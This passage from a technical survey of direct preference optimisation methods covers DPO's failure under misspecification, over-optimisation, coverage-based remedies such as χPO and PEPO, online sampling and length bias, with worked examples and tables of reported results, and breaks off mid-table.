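The guarantee for AuxDPO applies only when beta is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, where the implicit rewards change almost in proportion to the parameters. In the three-response example, AuxDPO's solution is θ = −1/(2β), while the true RLHF optimum is close to −1/(2β − 1). At a beta of 10 the two differ by about 5%. At a beta of 1 they are −0.5 and about −1, so AuxDPO moves the policy in the right direction but only about half as far as the RLHF optimum. Developers often use a beta of 0.1 or 0.01 for language models, and the theory doesn't show that AuxDPO finds the RLHF solution at those values.

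DPO's own failure can occur at any beta, because the projection result is exact and, in this example, the differences between implicit rewards are exactly proportional to θ. With a beta of 0.1 and data that almost always compares the first and third responses, θ would be 10. The policy would nearly always give the second-best response, and the probability of the best one would be about two in a billion.

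It is harder to judge whether large language models face the same conflict between comparisons. The example has one parameter for three responses, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model has thousands of times more parameters than UltraFeedback has responses, so the gradients of those responses are almost certainly linearly independent. In principle, if beta is large, small changes to the weights could fit every comparison at once, and the counts would no longer matter. The model could still go wrong on responses that nobody compared, because their probabilities depend on the same weights. Real training also stops well before fitting every pair, as the low share of corrected rankings shows.

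Linear independence also creates a problem for AuxDPO. If the gradients are independent, only δ = 0 satisfies the null-space condition on the training data. The auxiliary variables then differ from zero only because the penalty is soft and another term pushes them away from zero. In large models, AuxDPO may therefore work for a different reason from the one in the theory. Gopalan and colleagues tested how its advantage over DPO depends on the number of trainable parameters, and found that it did significantly better when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This supports their explanation, since such a model can express fewer rewards, but a run without the null-space penalty would be a more direct test.

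In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a separate analysis. They proved that RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best response distribution. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the reward model is the weaker of the two. Sampling new pairs during training doesn't always help a limited policy, even with a sampling method designed to bring DPO closer to the RLHF objective.

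They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. When they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better than a version of DPO that samples new pairs during training. When they instead limited the reward model by training only its last layers, DPO did better.

Shi and colleagues also explain why a policy may reach its limits before a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are. How good they are depends on both the reward and the reference model. This makes misspecification plausible in models much larger than the three-response example, although their experiments were small and they created the limits deliberately.

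## Over-optimisation and responses outside the data

In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO went wrong because the policy had too few parameters to fit every comparison. A large language model usually has more than enough, so it can fit a fixed set of pairs in many ways. Some of these put most of the probability on text that isn't in any of the pairs, yet their loss can be as low as that of a good fit. The loss can therefore keep falling after the model's answers have started to get worse.

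### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

A 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues gives a minimal example with one prompt, three possible responses and two raters who disagree about which of the first two responses is better. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each a probability of one in a billion and nearly all the probability to the third response, which nobody rated.

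Rafailov and colleagues saw the same freedom in a small recurrent network that chose paths through a tree. They fine-tuned it on three paths and then trained it on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss, all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and repeated DPO runs gave different results. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that both over-optimisation and likelihood displacement arise because DPO's implicit reward lacks a normalisation that would account for unseen responses.

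### Pairs with only one label

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded preference is 100%. The Bradley-Terry model can match that only with an infinite difference in reward. When raters disagree about a pair, the best-fitting difference is finite.

For a relative margin M, the DPO loss is −log σ(βM). This loss falls from 0.007 when βM is 5 to 0.00005 when βM is 10 but never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers it, if only slightly.

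Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analysed what minimises the DPO loss if no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. The loss approaches its minimum as the probability of every dispreferred response goes to zero. The preferred responses only need to keep some probability, however small, and the rest can go to any other responses, including ones outside the data. Beta affects how fast training approaches this state but not the state itself. A model with billions of parameters, trained with one label per pair, comes fairly close to meeting the two assumptions.

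Fisch and colleagues also used a bag-of-words model to show where the probability might go. Such a model gives each word a score and draws each word independently of the others. Suppose its vocabulary has four words with equal scores, and DPO trains it to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The two responses differ only in "cat" and "dog", so training raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount.

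| Change in the two scores | Relative margin | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.004% | Almost zero | 96% |

The preferred response gains a little probability, then loses nearly all its probability to a response that repeats the one word distinguishing it from the rejected response. Fisch and colleagues proved that training generally moves such a model in this direction, and that the preferred response declines faster when the two responses are similar. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because the best time to stop for similar pairs is too early for the others. A real language model takes context into account and would be much less likely to end up producing "cat cat cat", so the example shows the direction in which training pushes the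 model, not the likely outcome.

### Over-optimisation curves

Research on over-optimisation began with ordinary RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then optimised a policy against the second model and tracked the gold score, which followed smooth curves whose coefficients depended on the second model's size.

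In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for such curves in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta for each method. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the reference model and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

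For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved farthest from the reference model and over-optimised almost immediately. The largest model's win rate fell less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Correcting the loss for response length didn't remove the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

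The curves fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

win rate ≈ d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The experiments are therefore good evidence for a rise and fall, but not for this formula. With 256 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many runs.

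Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the summaries' win rate against the drop in the preferred responses' likelihood. As the drop grew, the win rate again rose and then fell.

Later experiments found the same decline in newer models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on the Reddit data, was already losing to its starting model in the second pass. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs didn't find the best model.

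The decline began later in these larger models than in some of the Pythia runs, where it started within the first pass. This is consistent with the effect of model size, but the learning rates and data also differed.

### Coverage and pessimism

Most of the theory about preventing over-optimisation depends on coverage, which describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy would write. One common measure compares a policy π with the distribution π_data that produced the responses:

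C = Σ π(y | x)² / π_data(y | x)

The sum is over all responses and is averaged over prompts. Suppose the data contains three responses with frequencies of 50%, 49% and 1%. A policy that always gives the first has a C of 2, and one that always gives the third has a C of 100. In typical guarantees, the error is proportional to √(C/N), where N is the number of pairs, so the second policy needs 50 times as much data for the same accuracy.

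The guarantee for DPO depends on the highest C of any policy the model could represent, because training might choose a policy that looks good only for lack of data. This value is infinite if some possible response never occurs in the data. A better guarantee depends only on the C of the policy one hopes to match.

Pessimism is the usual way to obtain the better guarantee. It means evaluating a policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. A policy then gains little from responses unlike any in the data, because some plausible reward function gives them a low reward.

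### Losses with a finite target

IPO doesn't use pessimism, but it removes the incentive to widen a margin forever. Its loss is

L = ( M − 1/(2β) )²

With a beta of 0.1, the target is a relative margin of 5, and the loss pushes the margin back down if it goes higher. The target is the same for every pair, however large the difference in quality. Fisch and colleagues found that extra evidence for a response can therefore reduce its margin over another. If raters prefer B to A and C to B, and the reference model gives all three the same probability, IPO separates A from C by 10. Adding a comparison in which C beats A reduces the separation to 6.7, because the target for that pair is also 5.

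IPO still does not constrain the absolute level of the two probabilities, so both can fall while M stays at its target. This may be why IPO reduced over-optimisation in the Pythia experiments but did not eliminate it in the smaller models.

Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that a familiar remedy, the supervised term, amounts to pessimism. They let an adversary choose a reward function that fits the comparisons but makes the policy look as bad as possible next to a baseline policy. The best response to this adversary is to minimise

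L = −log σ(βM) − λ log π(y_base | x)

where y_base is a response from the baseline. If the baseline responses are the preferred ones, this is DPO with a supervised term. The term keeps probability on responses that the data covers, leaving less for unseen ones. It does not limit the margin, since the dispreferred response's probability can still go to zero.

Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic DPO adds γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead, which is equivalent to a supervised term on samples from the reference model. If the two responses in a pair stand in for those samples, the dispreferred response also gets some support, and the best relative margin becomes finite:

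M = (1/β) × log(β/γ − 1)

With a beta of 0.1 and a γ of 0.01, this is about 22.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues (2024) changed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), a chi-squared divergence joins the KL divergence. It grows much faster when a response becomes far more likely than it was. In the loss, this replaces each log-ratio with

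φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The loss is then −log σ( βφ(z⁺) − βφ(z⁻) ), with a cap on the difference inside the brackets. Suppose beta is 0.1 and one response's reward is 1 higher than that of another, whose probability stays the same. The higher-reward response becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely under DPO's formula, but only about nine times more likely under χPO's. Overestimating the reward of a rare response therefore raises its probability far less under χPO.

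*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several remedies on summarisation with a beta of 0.01, which restrains the policy only weakly. Of the earlier methods, only χPO avoided over-optimisation. The paper's own method, IS-DPO, which reweights the offline data by importance sampling, also avoided over-optimisation while staying close to the reference model.

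χPO does little about likelihood displacement, however. The slope of φ with respect to the log-probability is 1 + z, so the incentive ratio is (1 + z⁺)/(1 + z⁻). In the first section's worked example, where the two log-probabilities had fallen by 5 and 15, this ratio is 1.007, hardly different from DPO's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes another loss, SquaredPO, that is meant to address both problems. In its tests on the Reddit data, SquaredPO resisted over-optimisation better than DPO and χPO.

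### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' main proposal brings back the separate reward model but still avoids reinforcement learning. A developer trains a reward model r on the preference data, scores both responses in each pair once, and trains the policy to match the difference:

L = ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βM )²

Here M is the relative margin of y₁ over y₂. Each pair has its own finite target, and the pairs need no preference labels. A pessimistic version uses several reward models to allow for errors in any one of them. For each batch, it fits the policy to the reward model that the policy already matches best, and it adds the KL term from pessimistic DPO.

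The main test used PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, and Reddit summaries. A separate "oracle" reward model relabelled the data and later graded the results. Fisch and colleagues then selected training sets in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so sets in which the longer summary was preferred at most half the time conflicted with its grading. On those sets, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models usually did best.

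That version's reward models were trained on subsets with deliberately different length preferences, so the researchers had to know which bias to guard against, which developers wouldn't normally know. They saw no gain when they instead used checkpoints from a single reward model's training run. The benefit was also small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no planted bias. There, the version with several reward models won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

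### An ensemble that needs no data distribution

The guarantees for χPO and the supervised term require some knowledge of how the responses in the data arose. Developers often lack it. UltraFeedback, for example, includes responses from proprietary models whose probabilities aren't available. Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, first released in February 2026, works without this knowledge:

1. Split the preference data into two or more parts.
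2. Train a separate adapter on each part with a DPO loss that asks for slightly smaller margins.
3. When generating, give each response the lowest probability that any adapter assigns to it, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose one adapter gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. If we ignore a correction for differences between the adapters, the combined policy takes the lower probability for each response, which gives 50%, 5% and 10%, and rescales these to 77%, 8% and 15%. It favours the response to which both adapters give a high probability, because a high probability from only one adapter may be due to chance.

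Exact sampling draws a response from one adapter and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the others agree. The main experiments used a faster approximation that takes the minimum across adapters for each token. The win rate rose and then stayed level instead of dropping when there were enough adapters (two for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama). At its best checkpoint, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised term. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

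PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO, since every adapter has to evaluate each token. It also doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

### Adding rating gaps

A preference label records which response won, but not by how much. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, add the difference between the two responses' ratings, G. Datasets such as UltraFeedback already contain these ratings. Their simplest loss, RDPO, is

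L = −log σ( βM − (β/β₁) G )

A smaller β₁ means more trust in the ratings. If β and β₁ are equal, a pair with a rating gap of 3 starts with a weight of 0.95, and one with a gap of 0.25 starts with 0.56, so the model learns more from clear differences. But RDPO only shifts DPO's curve, so a pair with one label still has no finite target.

Two variants do have one. RIPO uses a squared loss with a target of G/β₁ + 1/(2β). ML-RDPO adds (G − βM)²/(2V) to the ordinary DPO loss, where V is the assumed variance of the ratings. The added term is the distillation loss with ratings in place of a reward model's scores. ML-RDPO also lets a developer use ratings and preference labels from different pairs.

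Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, RDPO had the highest win rate against the starting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, followed by ML-RDPO. Both beat DPO, IPO, SimPO and distillation.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Policies the data must cover | Main further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and IPO | Every policy the model could represent | The loss is close to its minimum on the data |
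| DPO with a supervised term | The policy to be matched | The data covers a known baseline policy well |
| χPO | The policy to be matched | The reference model wrote the responses |
| Distillation | Every policy, since the pairs must include all possible responses | The reward model is correct |
| PEPO | The policy to be matched | Prompts and responses form a finite list, and the model can set each probability separately |

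PEPO's error bound grows with the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is not useful for real training, although PEPO's guarantee looks the least demanding. The bounds for χPO and the supervised term can cover neural networks in principle, but they don't apply to UltraFeedback unless the developer knows the data distribution. PEPO's better results on UltraFeedback are consistent with the theory, but averaging across an ensemble could also explain them.

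Viano and colleagues assume that both responses in a pair come from the same distribution. The responses' ratings need to be accurate only on average over that distribution for the error bounds of RDPO and ML-RDPO to avoid a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

### Sampling from the model during training

All these methods try to infer from fixed data what the policy might do outside it. A developer can also check directly by sampling from the policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that such sampling changes how much coverage the fixed data needs.

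Their argument against DPO uses three responses, and the reference model can produce only the first two. Suppose beta is 0.1 and DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly, but underestimates each by 0.01. Each then has e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which has zero probability under the reference model, so the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite.

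RLHF avoids this because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, no policy can gain more than 2R in reward over the reference model, so the penalty outweighs any gain once the KL divergence exceeds 2R/β. The data therefore needs to cover only policies within that distance. This condition is weaker but not always easy to meet, because a policy with a small KL divergence can still make a few responses far more likely than the reference model does.

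Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation, the unrelated 2024 method also called HyPO, adds this penalty to DPO. Its loss is

L = −log σ(βM) + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the policy generates new, unrated responses to the prompts, and training lowers the probability of those that have become much more likely than they are under the reference model. Online ComPO later used unrated samples for a similar purpose.

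| Model and training data | Measure | DPO | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Reddit summaries | Win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B, Reddit summaries | KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | Win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 28.4% | 30.7% |

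The Pythia figures are averages of three runs. The hybrid method had lower win rates than full RLHF in comparable experiments, but it needs no reward model.

Shifting probability to responses outside the data can sometimes help, though. Song and colleagues describe a model in which the scores of three responses depend on shared features, and the second response's features lie halfway between those of the other two. Suppose the data only shows that the second response beats the first. Training then shifts the model along the line from the first to the second, which favours the third most. If all three start with a probability of 33%, a shift that lowers the first to 9% also lowers the second to 24% and raises the third to 67%. If quality improves along the same line, DPO has made the best response the most likely, even though it wasn't in the data.

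### Offline and online DPO

Online DPO goes further than the hybrid method by also rating the new samples. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or other judge ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pair. Tajwar and colleagues tested such data on toy problems and full-scale language models in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They found that sampling from the policy and lowering the probability of bad responses have separate benefits, and recommended combining them. They argue that both help the model concentrate probability on a few good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data.

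Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline and online DPO by varying only how often the copy of the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the model's own responses. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the chat responses.

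| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Separate models were trained for mathematics and chat. GPT-4 Turbo judged the chat results shown here. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO still scored much higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval (62.8% against 39.4%), though the gap was smaller.

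The responses can come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Updating that copy every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it every step. An interval of 100 steps was enough on mathematics but made training unstable on chat prompts.

Online training also seemed to prevent likelihood displacement. On mathematics, the preferred responses' log-probabilities didn't fall much, and adding a supervised term didn't help. Many of the modified losses may therefore be less useful when the pairs come from the current policy.

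Fresh samples help less if only the dispreferred response is new. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that when the preferred responses stay fixed and the current policy supplies the dispreferred ones, DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so their quality limits the result. Selecting pairs carefully may not help much either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared ways of selecting pairs for online DPO under a fixed labelling budget and found that random selection was hard to beat.

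### What online sampling costs

Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs to train a model with only 8 billion parameters, and another 8 GPUs to generate responses. Online DPO also needs a judge that can rate new responses throughout training, so it cannot rely on a fixed set of human labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline methods therefore keep an advantage for prototypes and for developers with little compute. Less frequent updates make online training somewhat more efficient, because many responses can then be generated in parallel.

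DPO runs also often diverged suddenly, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to change Adam's epsilon, an optimiser setting, to make this less common. On mathematics, responses could collapse to a very short length if the reference model stayed fixed. On chat prompts, they grew longer because the reward model favoured longer responses.

The policy's choice of next token also became much less varied during online training on mathematics. A penalty for low entropy didn't reliably prevent this. Offline DPO showed no such loss of variety, but the measurement used responses from the unchanged starting model, so it couldn't have detected one.

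Online DPO with a reward model as the judge can over-optimise by exploiting the judge's errors, a problem that Gao and colleagues first studied. It can also damage skills that the judge doesn't measure. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3% and gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on chat alone.

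## Longer answers and other biases of style

Online DPO lengthened chat answers because its reward model gave higher scores to long ones. Offline DPO often lengthens them too, even when the preferred responses in the data are only slightly longer than the dispreferred ones. Both the ratings and the way the loss sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens contribute to this.

### Ratings that favour length

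The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that people and reward models tend to prefer longer answers even when quality is equal. The tendency is strong in MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of responses. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) found that when one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the judgments.

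Not all reward models favour longer answers, though. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five reward models picked a correct GSM8K solution over an incorrect one. A model built on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, by up to 25 percentage points. A developer who labels pairs with a reward model therefore can't assume that the labels will favour longer answers.

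### A loss that sums over tokens

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward is too. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes DPO depend on length even when the ratings are unbiased.

Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has changed the log-probability of every token in both responses by the same amount. The model has then learned nothing about which response is better, and the loss should still be 0.693. It isn't, unless the responses are equally long:

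| Preferred length | Dispreferred length | Change per token | Relative margin | Loss | Pair's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | +0.05 | +10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 300 | +0.05 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 300 | 100 | −0.05 | −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 300 | −0.05 | +10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

Lu and colleagues describe the first two rows, where DPO overestimates the reward of a longer preferred response and underestimates that of a shorter one. They conclude that pairs with a longer preferred response dominate training, which doesn't quite follow, because overestimating the reward lowers a pair's weight. But DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both responses. In the last two rows, where this happens, the pair with the longer preferred response has nearly three times the weight of the pair with the shorter one. Likelihood displacement may therefore contribute to verbosity, although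 Lu and colleagues don't make this argument.

The gradient also contains one term for every token. Every token except the last is an example of continuing instead of stopping, so training on a preference for a 300-token answer over a 100-token one pushes the model away from ending its answers early.

Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy, SamPO, that sums over the same number of tokens from each response. If one response has 300 tokens and the other has 100, SamPO draws 100 tokens at random from the longer one. They preferred this to averaging, which hides the variation between tokens.

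### How much longer the answers get

Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and dispreferred ones 75.7, and on Reddit summaries, where the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. Preferred responses were only 5% to 8% longer, but this was enough for DPO to produce answers about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller betas gave longer answers.

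The models had extrapolated beyond the dataset. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the models' own answers, but had little or no relation to it on responses from the dataset. A check on held-out pairs from the same dataset could therefore miss the length bias.

Answers also grew longer early in training. In a dialogue run, they were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first tenth of the first pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked in that period. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

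### R-DPO, a penalty on length

To counter this, they subtracted α for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result is R-DPO:

L = −log σ( βM + α|y⁺| − α|y⁻| )

M is the relative margin and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The new term changes only the pair's weight. With an α of 0.01, a pair whose preferred response has 300 tokens and whose rejected response has 100 starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the lengths are swapped, the pair starts with a weight of 0.88. The incentives to raise the preferred response's likelihood and to lower the rejected one's stay equal, so R-DPO doesn't address likelihood displacement.

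R-DPO kept answers close to the fine-tuned model's length. At the same beta, its win rate was slightly higher than DPO's on dialogue and slightly lower on summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. An R-DPO model with a small beta wrote answers about as long as those of a DPO model with a beta of 0.5, but its win rate was higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The R-DPO models had also moved further from the reference model, so length is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

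### SimPO and length-normalised DPO

SimPO replaces the sum with an average per token and drops the reference model:

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

The target margin, γ (gamma), is how far the preferred response's score must exceed the dispreferred response's before the pair's weight drops below 0.5. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the preferred response's average log-probability must be higher by 0.5, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as likely as the dispreferred response's.

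Length-normalised DPO also averages, but keeps the reference model:

L = −log σ( βΔ⁺/|y⁺| − βΔ⁻/|y⁻| )

As before, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since training began. If both responses have n tokens, this is ordinary DPO with a beta of β/n, which is why its betas look so large. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, gives a beta of 5, as does *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) for most of its models. For two 500-token answers, this is equivalent to a DPO beta of 0.01.

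Both losses divide each response's gradient by the response's length, so the incentive ratio is |y⁻|/|y⁺|. The ratio is 1/3 when the preferred response has 300 tokens and the dispreferred one has 100, and 3 when the lengths are swapped. If gradient norms grew in proportion to length, this ratio would be exactly in the middle of the disentanglement band. If they grow more slowly, a long preferred response gets too little weight, and its probability is more likely to fall.

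SimPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, while length-normalised DPO, like DPO, gives more weight to pairs on which the policy has improved little since training began.

### Measured lengths and win rates

Meng and colleagues tuned each method separately and reported answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate in per cent, then the average length in characters.

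| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 8.4 / 914 | 15.1 / 1,477 | 17.4 / 1,335 | 21.5 / 1,868 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 / 1,676 | 26.8 / 1,808 | 27.3 / 1,784 | 32.1 / 2,193 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 6.2 / 1,082 | 18.2 / 1,585 | 17.6 / 1,529 | 22.0 / 1,795 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 / 1,920 | 40.3 / 1,883 | 41.1 / 1,854 | 44.7 / 1,825 |

DPO made the two Base models' answers about 50% longer but barely changed the length of the Instruct models' answers. The Base models trained on UltraFeedback's fixed pairs, while the Instruct models trained on their own samples, which differed less in length. The Instruct models also already wrote long answers before DPO.

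R-DPO's answers were only 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, and its win rate was little different except for Mistral Base. SimPO had the best win rate throughout, but its answers were longer than DPO's in three of four cases. Meng and colleagues point to its length-controlled win rate, which they describe as consistently higher than the raw one, but for Mistral-Instruct it was not higher than the raw rate of 34.8%. SimPO is better understood as a way to improve answers at a given length than as a way to shorten them.

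Averaging is still essential to SimPO. Without it, the win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral-Base, and the answers became longer and repetitive. On Mistral-Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, though the answers got slightly shorter.

Whether averaging helps DPO depends on the data. It raised DPO's win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO, but lowered it on Mistral-Instruct from 26.8% to 21.7%. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to length bias, which was strong in the Mistral-Base dataset and nearly absent from the Mistral-Instruct one.

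Other tests of length normalisation have also had mixed results. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) says that length-normalised DPO produces more concise answers and makes training more stable. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which weights tokens by the attention they receive, found that adding length normalisation clearly hurt its results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It notes that length normalisation effectively lowers beta, so a comparison can easily confuse the effect of normalisation with that of a lower beta.

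### Removing too much or too little

R-DPO has also had a modest effect in repeated rounds of DPO. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), it cut the average response length from 1,709 to 1,613 and barely changed the AlpacaEval score, from 13.13 to 13.07. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward cut the length less, to 1,689, and lowered the score to 12.19.

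Ferrara and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on MultiPref, with three runs per method. They measured the length of new answers and how accurately the implicit reward predicted held-out human judgments. The gap in the table is this accuracy on pairs of answers that differ clearly in length minus the accuracy on the other pairs. A positive gap suggests that the model has learned the raters' preference for longer answers.

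| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, tokens | Gap | Llama-3.1-8B, tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, and the difference was clear on the smaller model, although Lu and colleagues had found that SamPO reduced verbosity. Equalising the number of tokens does not correct for raters who prefer long answers, and this dataset includes many such raters.

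R-DPO removed most of the lengthening. Ferrara and colleagues interpret its negative gap as a new preference for short answers, though strictly it shows only that the model predicted the judgments less well where lengths differed. The penalty was also hard to set. At the published α of 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens, so the researchers used 0.005.

Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), learns the size of the correction, θ, during training. It adds θ to βM when the preferred response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the dispreferred one, and subtracts θ when the dispreferred response is longer by at least that ratio. This removed about half of DPO's lengthening.

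Half may or may not be the right amount, because some long answers really are better. Ferrara and colleagues proved that preference labels can't determine the right amount, because a bias that all raters share fits the data exactly as well as a real advantage of long answers. In BA-DPO, the split between bias and real advantage depends on the training dynamics. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and θ has its own, much higher learning rate, so θ absorbs most of the preference for length before the policy does.

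### What SimPO costs

In Meng and colleagues' implementation, SimPO takes about 20% less training time and 10% less memory than DPO because it needs no reference model. But without a reference model, its loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate, and they rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent this.

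After users reported that the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct model had become worse at other tasks, they repeated the training at lower learning rates:

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
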